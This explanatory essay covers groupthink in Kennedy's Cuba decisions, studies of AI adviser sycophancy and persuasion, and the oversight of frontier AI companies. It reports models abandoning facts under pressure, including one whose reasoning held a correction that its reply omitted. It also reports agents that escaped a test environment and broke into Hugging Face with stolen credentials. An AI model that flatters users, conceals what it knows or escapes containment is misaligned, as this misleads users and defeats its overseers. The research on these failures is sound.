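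On the eve of the landing, Kennedy cancelled an air strike meant to destroy the rest of Castro's air force. Rusk offered to let Bissell and another senior CIA official take their objections directly to the president, but they saw no point. Kennedy said afterwards that he had not understood control of the air to be essential and that the Joint Chiefs could have made the point more forcefully. The strike might not have saved the brigade, because Castro could send up to 13,500 regular soldiers against it within 12 hours.

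### Groupthink

In *Groupthink*, an early draft of his theory, Janis defines groupthink as a way of thinking in which members of a close-knit group want agreement so much that they stop appraising the alternatives realistically. He thought the main cause was cohesion, meaning the members' attachment to one another and to the group. He also blamed isolation from outsiders, leaders who push a favourite option, and the lack of a methodical procedure. He later added stress and members who think alike.

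Much of what Janis described did happen in 1961. Kennedy let the CIA's representatives answer each doubt immediately, without asking whether anyone else shared it. When he asked those at the table for their votes, he did not call on Schlesinger, whose misgivings he knew. His brother Robert Kennedy, the attorney general, took Schlesinger aside at a party and told him not to push his objections any further. Janis called people who shield a leader in this way "mindguards", and counted Rusk among them for not passing on the objections of Bowles and two other officials.

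But Janis went too far when he wrote that none of Kennedy's advisers had questioned the CIA's assumptions, since Mann had done so in writing. Schlesinger is also an awkward example, because he kept his doubts and said little, and Janis distinguished deliberate silence from groupthink, in which members sincerely come to share the group's view. The distinction affects the remedy, since a silent doubter may only need to be asked, while a group that has truly stopped doubting needs a critic from outside.

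In *Revisiting the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam Decisions 25 Years Later* (1998), Roderick Kramer argued that group dynamics mattered less than Janis had thought. He used declassified documents, oral histories and memoirs to make the case that Kennedy judged his options mainly by their political consequences, especially the danger to his reputation. Kennedy's worry about disbanding the brigade fits Kramer's account well, but the account does not explain why he misunderstood the fallback plan. The badly run meetings still explain a good part of that misunderstanding. A more open discussion might have revealed that the White House and the CIA were counting on different rescues if the landing failed.

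Experiments have given Janis's main claim little support. *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) reviewed 11 laboratory studies in which researchers made some groups more cohesive than others, for instance by putting friends together or telling members that their personalities were compatible. Cohesion mostly made no difference or had mixed effects, and in several studies members of cohesive groups censored themselves less. An analysis combining nine studies found no overall link between cohesion and the quality of decisions. These studies do not completely rule out his claim, because temporary groups in a laboratory may never become as close as a president's inner circle.

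The results for leadership were much more consistent. Groups whose leaders pushed a solution usually shared fewer facts or considered fewer options. In one study, such groups accepted the leader's solution even though members privately agreed with it less, which is close to what happened to Schlesinger. A statistical analysis of ten historical cases likewise found that faulty structures and procedures mattered and that cohesion hardly did. If so, leaders would do better to keep their own preferences quiet and organise the discussion properly than to make their advisers like one another less.

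### The missile crisis

On 16 October 1962 Kennedy learned that an American spy plane had photographed missile sites in Cuba. He gathered a group of advisers, soon known as ExComm, who debated in secret for six days before he announced a naval blockade.

This time the advisers weighed competing options, mainly a blockade and an air strike, whereas in 1961 the CIA had defended a single plan. They split into subgroups, wrote up the case for each option, then exchanged papers and criticised them. They consulted people outside the inner circle, including Llewellyn Thompson, who had just returned from serving as ambassador in Moscow and knew the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. Kennedy stayed away from some meetings, which let people speak more freely, although he was also keeping up his campaign appearances so that nobody would suspect a crisis.

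Janis based many of his remedies on this group. He advised leaders to:

- ask every member to act as a critic, and accept criticism themselves;
- set up separate groups to study the same question under different leaders;
- have members test the ideas on trusted colleagues, and bring in outside experts to challenge the group;
- appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the majority;
- hold a "second-chance" meeting for remaining doubts before making a final choice.

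He admitted that these steps could cost time, cause resentment and make leaks more likely.

For decades the best-known account of the debate was *Thirteen Days*, Robert Kennedy's posthumous memoir, which portrays him as leading the supporters of a blockade against more reckless colleagues. *Robert Kennedy and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2007) traces the heroic view of his role to this book, which the president's speechwriter helped to put together. But the president had secretly recorded the meetings, and scholars have had access to the tapes since 1997 (Schwarz, *The Real Cuban Missile Crisis*, 2013). Sheldon Stern, the first outsider to hear them, found that Robert Kennedy was one of the group's most persistent hawks. He backed the blockade only briefly and reluctantly, and the Joint Chiefs never backed it, Stern writes for History News Network.

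Stern's *The Cuban Missile Crisis in American Memory* gives most of the credit to the president for resisting both his civilian advisers and the Joint Chiefs. Near the end, Kennedy was more willing than most of ExComm to trade American missiles in Turkey for the Soviet ones in Cuba. He settled the matter with a handful of advisers, and his brother privately promised the Soviet ambassador that the missiles in Turkey would be removed, which most of ExComm did not know. The group was therefore smallest and most secretive when it made one of its most important decisions.

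The procedures still seem to have helped. On the first day Kennedy expected to bomb the missile sites, and the days of argument gave him a better option and time to change his mind. Clark McCauley, whose 1989 analysis Esser summarises, treats the crisis as two decisions. The group quickly agreed on a tough military response, which McCauley classed as groupthink, and then chose carefully between kinds of response. He checked each decision for eight conditions thought to cause groupthink and found five in the careful choice of a blockade, the same number as in the Bay of Pigs decision. We therefore cannot tell the good decision from the bad one by counting these conditions.

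Two decisions are also too few to separate the effect of better meetings from that of a warier president or much higher stakes. The Pentagon estimated that an invasion would cause 18,500 American casualties in its first ten days, even without nuclear explosions (National Security Archive, 2012). A president who wanted to bomb Cuba could have run the same meetings and found plenty of support.

### Why Kennedy could learn

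The Bay of Pigs invasion failed quickly and in public. The brigade landed on 17 April and surrendered on the afternoon of 19 April, according to the Cuba Study Group (1961), the inquiry Kennedy set up. Nobody could spend years blaming hidden saboteurs, as Lysenko did when his farming methods failed. Kennedy also suffered personally for the mistake. He took responsibility in public, and Bowles described him at a cabinet meeting the day after the surrender as "really quite shattered". The heads of the CIA and its covert operations soon had to resign.

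But the inquiry was not fully independent, because three of its four members (Robert Kennedy, the head of the CIA and the head of the navy) had known about the plan in advance. It still criticised the Joint Chiefs and the officials who had run the operation. The administration also did not reconsider its aim. When officials urged caution at a meeting that week, Robert Kennedy attacked them, and by May the government had reaffirmed that it wanted Castro's downfall.

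The CIA learned less than the president did. Its inspector general concluded in a report that officials should have told Kennedy frankly to halt the operation. The agency's new director, John McCone, burned most of the report's 20 copies to keep it from critics. Warner thinks the quarrel over the report helped a generation of CIA officers keep believing that one more air strike would have saved the brigade. An organisation may learn little from even a clear defeat if it controls the record of what went wrong.

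Kennedy could not control the record in the same way. Newspapers had reported the invasion preparations beforehand, Congress could question his officials, and Republicans could use the defeat against him. These outsiders did not always push him towards caution. Fear of what rivals would say had helped persuade him to approve the landing, and Fulbright, who had opposed it, urged an invasion of Cuba when Kennedy briefed congressional leaders in October 1962. But whatever policy outsiders preferred, they were still useful because they kept Kennedy from hiding a failure.

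A group made powerful by AI would probably still notice a military defeat within days, but without elections or rivals, the failure might do it little harm. The loss of outsiders seems most serious, because a leader who sets up subgroups and appoints a devil's advocate can also dismiss them.

In one respect AI could make a bad plan easier to stop. Kennedy felt pressure to use the brigade partly because 1,500 disappointed men would talk if he sent them home. A leader could switch off an AI workforce without that worry.

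## AI as adviser to leaders and to the public

An *AI adviser* is an AI system that someone consults about what is true or what to do. It has no career or family to protect, so it could give a leader the bad news that Mao's provincial officials had good reason to hide. But somebody has to build and configure it, and today's systems are prone to *sycophancy*, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Ordinary people consult the same systems, so whoever controls them could also use them to influence the public.

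### Two readings of the Wuhan outbreak

Carl Shulman, who studies the likely effects of advanced AI, made the hopeful case in an 80,000 Hours interview with Rob Wiblin. He argued that leaders want policies that work or at least prove popular, and that some will lose power without them. Leaders can use AI systems that their own allies have built or checked, so they have less reason to suspect a trick. They can also act on the advice without first convincing everyone else.

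Shulman's main example is COVID-19. Local officials in Wuhan may have held back news of the outbreak to protect their careers. With good AI, Shulman argues, leaders in Beijing could have worked out what was happening from scattered reports and seen a forecast that the outbreak might cost trillions of dollars and damage the party. The local officials could have consulted an AI adviser too, and its recommendation would have helped protect them from blame for reporting the outbreak. An American president could have learned early on that the government's disease agency was blocking other laboratories' tests while its own did not work. Shulman adds that once everyone knows what an honest adviser recommends, a politician who ignores the advice and fails will look much worse.

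*Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) draws almost the opposite lesson from the same outbreak. China had built an online disease-reporting system after the SARS epidemic of 2003, but officials in Wuhan did not use it. They punished the doctor who first reported the illness and kept announcing "no new cases" until important local political meetings were over. Beijing already had the technology to learn of an outbreak, but the system failed because the people who had to enter the data were afraid.

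Farrell and colleagues think of governments as systems that learn from feedback. Democracies get it from votes, protests and newspapers. Autocracies suppress most of this and rely on numbers instead, so machine learning looks very attractive to them. But the leader's ideology influences what officials set the system to maximise, which data they give it and how they read the results, so the output may reflect the leader's prejudices. If the police use old arrest records to train a system that identifies likely dissidents, it will flag the groups they already suspect. They will then arrest more people from those groups, and the new arrests will seem to confirm the prediction. People in a democracy can at least protest about this in public.

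Xi Jinping, China's leader, had long credited big data and AI with helping his campaign against rural poverty. He later acknowledged that officials had moved people from their village homes into city apartments to improve the figures.

*Spirals of Delusion* came out shortly before ChatGPT and is mostly about systems trained on a government's own records. A current AI model is also trained on a vast amount of text that the government did not write. It would easily have identified a rice yield of 450 tonnes per hectare as impossible. It would have been much less reliable at detecting a county that overstated its harvest by a believable 20%. That would have required independent evidence, such as market prices or villagers' letters, which Beijing was not getting in 1959.

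Shulman also worries about regimes that damage their own judgement. A ruling party might measure officials' loyalty and use AI optimised to raise the scores. Sincere believers would score best, so the officials whom the AI had convinced most thoroughly would rise to the top. Mikhail Gorbachev, who led the Soviet Union while thinking that much of its system was terrible, would probably not have risen. In Iran, ruling clerics might notice that some AI systems weakened people's faith and others strengthened it. They could quickly agree to use more of the second kind, including on themselves, and then compete to seem the most devout, which could produce a deluded leadership even if nobody wanted one.

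Shulman's remedies are modest. Researchers could explain the danger clearly enough that regimes avoid it out of self-interest, and companies in freer countries could refuse to supply such systems. Refusing would achieve less if equally good models were free to download.

Shulman's argument works best for a leader who wants a result and has no stake in how it is achieved, as with a vaccine. It works less well when the leader's authority depends on a particular policy. Mao wanted bigger harvests, but he still removed Peng Dehuai, the defence minister who told him what was going wrong. An AI adviser might do slightly better than Peng, because a leader could hardly suspect it of wanting his job. But it would also be easier to remove, since the leader could ask for a more agreeable version.

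### How long AI models hold out

A stubborn leader needs an adviser that keeps disagreeing. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models would do this, using 100 questions that each contained a false assumption. An AI model played a user who believed the falsehood, never gave ground and made a new one-sentence argument each turn. Each conversation ended when the model under test asserted the falsehood as its own view, or after 25 turns. The researchers also ran a version with 100 questions that assumed a stereotype.

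| Model | Accepted the falsehood within 5 turns | Within 25 turns | Accepted the stereotype within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 62% |

The figures for falsehoods include the 2–8% of questions on which the model did not state the correct fact even at the start. Claude Sonnet 5, one of the models tested, judged all the conversations, which may have biased its own result, although a human who checked 100 of the judgements agreed with 88.

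Some models produce written reasoning before they answer, which the researchers could read. In 50–89% of the analysed turns in which such a model gave in, its reasoning still contained the correct answer. In one conversation about how traffic lights detect cars, DeepSeek's reasoning identified agreement with the user as a lie and included a plan to add a correction, but the reply omitted it. This is closer to Schlesinger keeping quiet about the Bay of Pigs than to a group sincerely losing its doubts.

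Few people would argue about traffic lights for 25 turns, so the last two columns exaggerate the problem for ordinary users. They may be about right for a ruler who is used to winning arguments.

Models do better on gentler tests. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) measured how often 17 models, many of them small or fairly old, reversed their stance on a topic. The rate ranged from 5.3% for Gemini 3 Flash to 55.7% for Mistral-7B, and more capable models tended to be less sycophantic. Anthropic reports that its Claude Sonnet 5 is markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but slightly more likely to be too discouraging or moralising. Sonnet 5 still abandoned three-quarters of the facts in the 25-turn test, so a model can improve a lot by its developer's measures and still yield easily to repeated pressure.

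A single score can also hide which kind of pressure changes a model's answers. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, put 240 short moral dilemmas to 11 leading models and replayed each exchange with different replies from the user. In some replies the user stated the opposite verdict, and in others the user only challenged the answer. How often a model gave way to one did not predict how often it gave way to the other (correlation −0.01). When the user stated a fairly confident opposite opinion, GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often than when the user said nothing, but a mild challenge added only 5 points. For Claude Haiku 4.5 the figures were 13 and 22 points, and Claude Opus 5 did not move under either kind of pressure.

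Huang and Zhang also found that models yielded to users' opinions far more on close calls. A confident opposite opinion moved Claude Sonnet 5 by 25.5 points on average, but by about 92 points on the ten dilemmas where its own answers had been most evenly split. Changing a verdict on a close call can be reasonable, but here the user had supplied an opinion and no new facts. Subordinates usually settle the easy questions, so a head of government mostly sees the close ones. A leader would therefore probably find an AI adviser less firm than its average score suggests. Developers have released newer models since these tests, and those may do better on the same measurements.

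### When agreement looks like evidence

Even a small amount of flattery can do a lot of harm if the user takes it for an independent opinion. Suppose a minister is 60% sure of something false, which means odds of 1.5 to 1. She thinks her AI adviser is four times as likely to agree with a true claim as with a false one, so she multiplies the odds by four each time it agrees. After three agreements her odds are

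1.5 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 96,

which is a confidence of 96/97, or about 99%. But if the adviser agrees with everything, its agreement is just as likely when she is wrong. The correct multiplier is 1, and she should still be 60% sure.

Now suppose the adviser flatters her half the time, agreeing with whatever she claims, and is honest the other half, when it agrees with 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. Overall it agrees with 90% of true claims and 60% of false ones, so each agreement should multiply her odds by 1.5. Three agreements, each based on fresh evidence, would raise her confidence to about 84%. The adviser objects only when it is being honest, so an objection keeps its full value and should divide her odds by four, a larger shift than three agreements would produce.

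Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, built a fuller model of this problem. They wanted to explain cases in which people became certain of outlandish beliefs after long conversations with chatbots. One group has documented almost 300 of them. The simulated user reasons perfectly and begins undecided between a truth and a falsehood. Each round has four steps:

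1. The user states one of the two views. The more confident the user is in a view, the more likely they are to state it.
2. The chatbot draws two facts about the question. Each has a 60% chance of supporting the truth and a 40% chance of supporting the falsehood.
3. The chatbot reports one fact. An impartial reply picks one at random, while a sycophantic reply gives whatever best supports the user's stated view, even if it has to invent it.
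4. The user updates their belief, assuming that the chatbot picked the fact at random.

Each reported fact changes the user's odds by a factor of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so the user becomes 99% sure of the falsehood only after hearing 12 more facts that point to it than facts that point to the truth. This almost never happens with an impartial chatbot. When every reply is sycophantic, half of the users become that sure of the falsehood within 100 rounds and the other half become sure of the truth, depending largely on which view they stated first. Even one sycophantic reply in ten makes false certainty significantly more common.

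It helps to stop the chatbot inventing facts, but this does not solve the problem. If the user states the falsehood, at least one of the two real facts will support it

1 − 0.6² = 64%

of the time, compared with 40% for a fact picked at random. By this arithmetic, a chatbot that is always sycophantic but never lies will on average push users further into error once they are more than about 71% sure of the falsehood. Below that point it will tend to pull them back towards the truth.

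Chandra and colleagues also simulated users who know that the chatbot may be flattering them and try to work out how much. These users did far better, but flattery still misled some of them, especially when the chatbot used it in no more than half of its replies, because heavier flattery was easy to spot. They were more vulnerable to a chatbot that selected true facts than to one that invented facts, because selection left fewer signs. In some of these conditions, the extra risk was small.

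Chandra and colleagues suggest that the model could also apply to "yes-men" around powerful people. It may fit an insulated leader better than it fits most chatbot users, because the simulated user has no other source of information. Most people also hear from friends and newspapers that don't choose their facts to please them.

### What flattery does to real people

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, asked 557 people to work out a rule for sets of three numbers, given 2, 4, 6 as the first example. The rule was that all the numbers must be even. In each of three rounds, people gave a guess and said how sure they were, and between rounds a chatbot gave them another example. Someone who guesses "numbers that go up by two" learns very little from 8, 10, 12, which fits the guess, but a lot from 2, 8, 14, which shows that the guess is wrong.

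About 30% of people found the rule when the examples were random, but only 6% did with an ordinary version of GPT-5.1. That was similar to the 8% who found it with a chatbot instructed to confirm their guesses. The ordinary version also raised people's confidence about as much as deliberately sycophantic ones did. With a chatbot instructed to praise people enthusiastically, 12% found the rule, which was no worse than with the ordinary one, so the choice of examples probably mattered more than the compliments. Batista and Griffiths compared chatbots only with one another, so we can't tell from their experiment whether people would have done better without AI.

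The same limitation applies to *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). In one experiment, 804 people read about a personal dispute and then an AI response that either took their side or did not. In another, people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. Sycophantic AI made people less willing to repair the relationship, yet they trusted it more.

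*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) did include people who got no AI advice, and its results were much more encouraging. Each of the 1,500 participants faced ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money, how much to give a stranger and which public policies to support. They first indicated which way they were leaning. Some then talked to a standard chatbot, some to one instructed to be more sycophantic, and some to nobody.

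The standard chatbot was sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. It also improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations on questions with a correct answer. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% expected the chatbot to push people further apart.

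This is probably because the chatbot's answers, though flattering, included some things the users had not thought of. In the number game, by contrast, people had only the examples the chatbot selected. A flattering adviser can therefore still improve a decision if it has information the user lacks and shares enough of it.

But the more sycophantic version eliminated the benefit, leaving its users about as far apart as people who had talked to nobody. A company selling to the public has some reason not to make its chatbot this sycophantic, because people found this version less useful and less enjoyable. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the same opening messages to 54 other models and found that their standard chatbot was typical and that models were not becoming steadily more sycophantic. People do not seem to want complete neutrality either. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants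 felt an objective chatbot treated them with less respect than an ordinary one did, although their confidence rose by about the same amount with both.

These market pressures would protect a ruler less than they protect a customer. The officials who choose and configure the ruler's AI would have the same reasons to please him as his other subordinates do. They could gradually make the AI more flattering, and he might never compare it with the standard version.

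### AI that sets out to persuade

ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to figures that Conlon and Schwardmann cite. Whoever controls such a system might go beyond flattering its users and try to change their minds. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured how well AI persuades people in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with one of ten British policy proposals, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and then rated their agreement again. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

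AI moved opinion by about 13 points more than an unrelated chat did, compared with 4.7 for ordinary people, 7.2 for the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, and 8.3 for elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics, spent eight hours on paid research and stood to win up to £1,000. They then had two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but this raised their result only to 9.7 points. Of the people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to humans, depending on the group.

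The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it could supply. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When limited to roughly human length and speed, the AI did no better than the coached debaters. In a separate experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for Save the Children.

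Legislators' letters with long arguments had worked no better than letters that barely gave a reason. Unlike a letter, the AI could respond to one person's particular doubts, writing about 1,800 words over six exchanges. Hackenburg and colleagues measured opinions straight after a conversation that people had agreed to have, so the lasting effect outside an experiment is probably smaller.

Hidden persuasion may well be weaker than open persuasion. If AI persuades mainly by supplying a lot of information, a chatbot that slipped its arguments into conversations about other things could hardly supply as much without users noticing.

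In that case a company would struggle to quietly shift a country's politics through everyday chats. A government that openly promoted its policies through AI might have more success, at least with people willing to talk to it. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test what happens when every adviser a person can consult leaves out the same facts.

### One elite or two

*Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) mathematically models how an elite would use cheap persuasion if it still needed majority support. In the basic version, a single elite learns in each period which of two policies it wants, and its preference can change between periods. It gains *H* if it gets that policy, which requires the support of at least half the public. Moving public support by an amount *x* costs *c*(*x*), and large moves cost disproportionately more than small ones. If only the current period mattered, the elite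 would raise support just to 50% whenever this cost less than *H*, and otherwise leave opinion alone.

Suppose, for illustration, that *H* is 1 and *c*(*x*) is 100*x*². Moving opinion by 10 points then costs 100 × 0.1² = 1, which equals *H*, so the elite will move it no further. If AI cuts the cost of persuasion to a quarter, the limit rises to 20 points.

An elite that expects to change its mind also benefits from a divided public. Reversing a policy that 80% of people support means moving opinion by 30 points, while reversing one that 55% support means moving it by only 5, at one thirty-sixth of the cost. Kunievsky proves that any change a single elite makes to public opinion moves it towards an even split. Cheaper persuasion makes this happen faster.

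This result can change when two elites with opposite aims take turns in power. An evenly divided public is easy for the current leader to steer, but also for the rival who comes next. The leader may therefore prefer a majority too large for the rival to overturn. In the example with a 10-point limit, support above 60% would be safe from a rival with only one period to act. With a 20-point limit, support would have to exceed 70%. Competition can therefore make the public more united, and whether easier persuasion increases or reduces division depends on how difficult opinion is to shift and where it starts.

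In Kunievsky's model, the elite always knows which policy it wants and is never mistaken about it, so the model cannot show whether errors would be corrected. It does suggest that the need for a majority is a weak check on rulers who can easily manufacture one. A rival is only a partial remedy, because competition gives each side a reason to fix opinion so firmly that the other cannot shift it, and later evidence might not shift it either. The persuasion experiments suggest that changing minds has not become as easy as the model's extreme cases require, since the large effects came from conversations that people had chosen to have.

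### Would chatbots spread the expert view?

The philosopher Dan Williams is more hopeful and argues that chatbots draw public opinion towards expert consensus. Conlon and Schwardmann's results fit this fairly well, because a typical chatbot brought people with opposite leanings closer together and made their beliefs more accurate. Similarly, Shulman's best guess is that even an AI built by conservatives would tell a conservative that vaccines work, partly because people who refuse them are more likely to die. A company would also have trouble building a model that reasons well about computer code and badly about medicine without anyone noticing.

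But people like news that flatters their side. Shulman thinks few would buy an AI that openly offered to lie to them, but some would accept one that promised to protect their faith or values. AI could also produce polished arguments for positions that hardly any expert would defend. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which AI talked people out of conspiracy theories and others in which it talked people into them, so AI's effect on beliefs depends heavily on what its developers and users want it to do.

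Expert consensus can be wrong too. A chatbot that had learned from the childcare books of the 1960s would have told parents to lay their babies on their fronts, and it would have reached more parents than the books did. But a good AI model could also have taken just a few minutes to combine the two studies that existed by 1970. Chatbots would help correct such mistakes if they checked the evidence behind a consensus, but would help prolong them if they only repeated the consensus.

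### Better tools for a few people

Rose Hadshar, who set out the case that AI could concentrate power, favours building AI tools that improve people's reasoning. People who can tell what is going on have a better chance of resisting a power grab. Not everyone would have to use these tools if, as Hadshar suspects, journalists and judges are the more important check.

AI advisers could probably make a difference even if only a few people used them. A leader who learns something useful from an AI adviser can act on it without persuading the country first. Officials also copy colleagues they trust, as American legislators did after their officemates heard a briefing. Shulman similarly argues that if just 5% of voters switched sides because of honest AI forecasts, the gap between two parties would change by 10 points, enough to decide most close races.

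But the people who most need such tools may be the least likely to use them. Most of the invited Brazilian mayors skipped the talk on reminder letters, and few American state legislators looked at the free data on their own voters. A ruler who has stopped listening to critics would probably not choose an AI adviser that repeats their criticism.

Tools that only a ruling group had could even make the problem worse. They would help the group avoid ordinary blunders, including ones that might have made it lose power, but wouldn't make it care about harm to other people. If only a few people are going to have these tools, it would be better if they were judges, journalists, opposition politicians and auditors, who can use them to find a government's mistakes and have some power to act on what they find.

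These users would also need to trust the tools. Shulman gives the example of someone who asks ChatGPT how the government should regulate OpenAI, the company that makes it, and receives a proposal that strongly favors OpenAI. The proposal might be right, but the user cannot tell from the answer. Asking a second model would help only if it did not share the first one's blind spots. Shulman therefore thinks society may need to work hard on ways to test whether AI advisers are honest, and politicians may trust only systems that their own side has built or inspected. A court or newspaper could not inspect a model without access to it, which the company that built it could refuse unless the law required it.

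## Frontier AI companies: whether outside criticism still reaches them

A *frontier AI company*, one that develops the most capable AI systems, can keep outsiders from inspecting its models and its decisions. Today's frontier companies are still exposed to criticism from rivals, investors and outspoken staff, and in the autumn of 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI changed plans after objections. But they decided much of what their critics could see and publish, and they are handing more of their research to AI systems.

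### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, got an unusually close look at how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that Anthropic could turn down individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models.

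METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Test scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, but other ways of analysing them gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure was 1.4. The team would not have been surprised if the true speed-up were 1.3 or 3.

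Readers cannot easily judge between these figures, because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because other developers could use the confidential details to speed up their own work. METR kept control of its methods and conclusions and could tell readers where a redaction mattered. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, Brinsa reports.

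The company's reason is plausible, since a description of what had sped up its research would be useful to a rival. The redactions also did not hide an alarming conclusion, because METR published its main estimate. But a company could give the same reason for redacting embarrassing evidence, and an outsider would have no way to tell the difference.

The private data did reveal a gap between what Anthropic knew and what it told the public. In August, its public Risk Report described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private version's numbers that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. With so much uncertainty, 1.97 is practically the same as 2, so someone who read only the public report would have been more reassured than the evidence justified.

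In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, in an amended filing for investors, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress in its safety policy. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. The timing suggests that METR's criticism had some influence, but Anthropic may have been about to reach the same conclusion anyway.

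An earlier review shows outside criticism reaching a company in a more ordinary way. In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's case that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. For example, Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no" when summarising a small staff survey. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report as the two had discussed.

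### Independence by permission

Anthropic has offered different evaluators different terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company could have vetoed their entire review. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. This is somewhat reassuring, but a reviewer who knows about a veto may write more cautiously from the start.

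In October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access like an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that evaluators should own no shares in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR seems to meet the financial condition, since METR's *Updates* reports that it raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, but it still needs Anthropic's permission to come back.

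A committee of British MPs has been testing how far that permission extends. On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked for the unredacted assessment. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on the company's behalf on 4 December, accepting that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and calling it a trade-off. Byrne (2026), under the same title, replied that day that a reason not to publish material did not justify withholding it from a committee, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

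Byrne's argument is good because the committee is not a rival developer. Anthropic could answer that every extra reader makes a leak more likely, but it had already trusted METR's staff with the information, so it is evidently willing to share secrets with outsiders it chooses. An evaluator chosen by the company can be honest and competent, as METR appears to be, and still be a weaker check than a body that can insist on seeing the evidence.

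The American commentator Zvi Mowshowitz accepts the redactions if there would have been no report without them. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, also backs the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. On 1 October *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), OpenAI accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

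ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no further details.

Korbak said that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. The researchers wrote that he had carefully removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In an open letter to the company's safety oversight bodies on 8 October, the researchers also warned that the dismissals had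 made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI responded with a public statement and an internal memo, according to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

Outsiders cannot settle this without seeing what the researchers sent and which rules applied. Both sides could be partly right, because an employee can break a genuine confidentiality rule by telling an evaluator something it ought to know. Companies have reason to worry about where their information goes. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, although it believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

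The dismissals could discourage criticism even if OpenAI's account is entirely accurate. A researcher who doesn't know exactly what the three did wrong can stay safe by telling evaluators less. OpenAI could reduce this effect by explaining the rule the three broke, as far as confidentiality allows.

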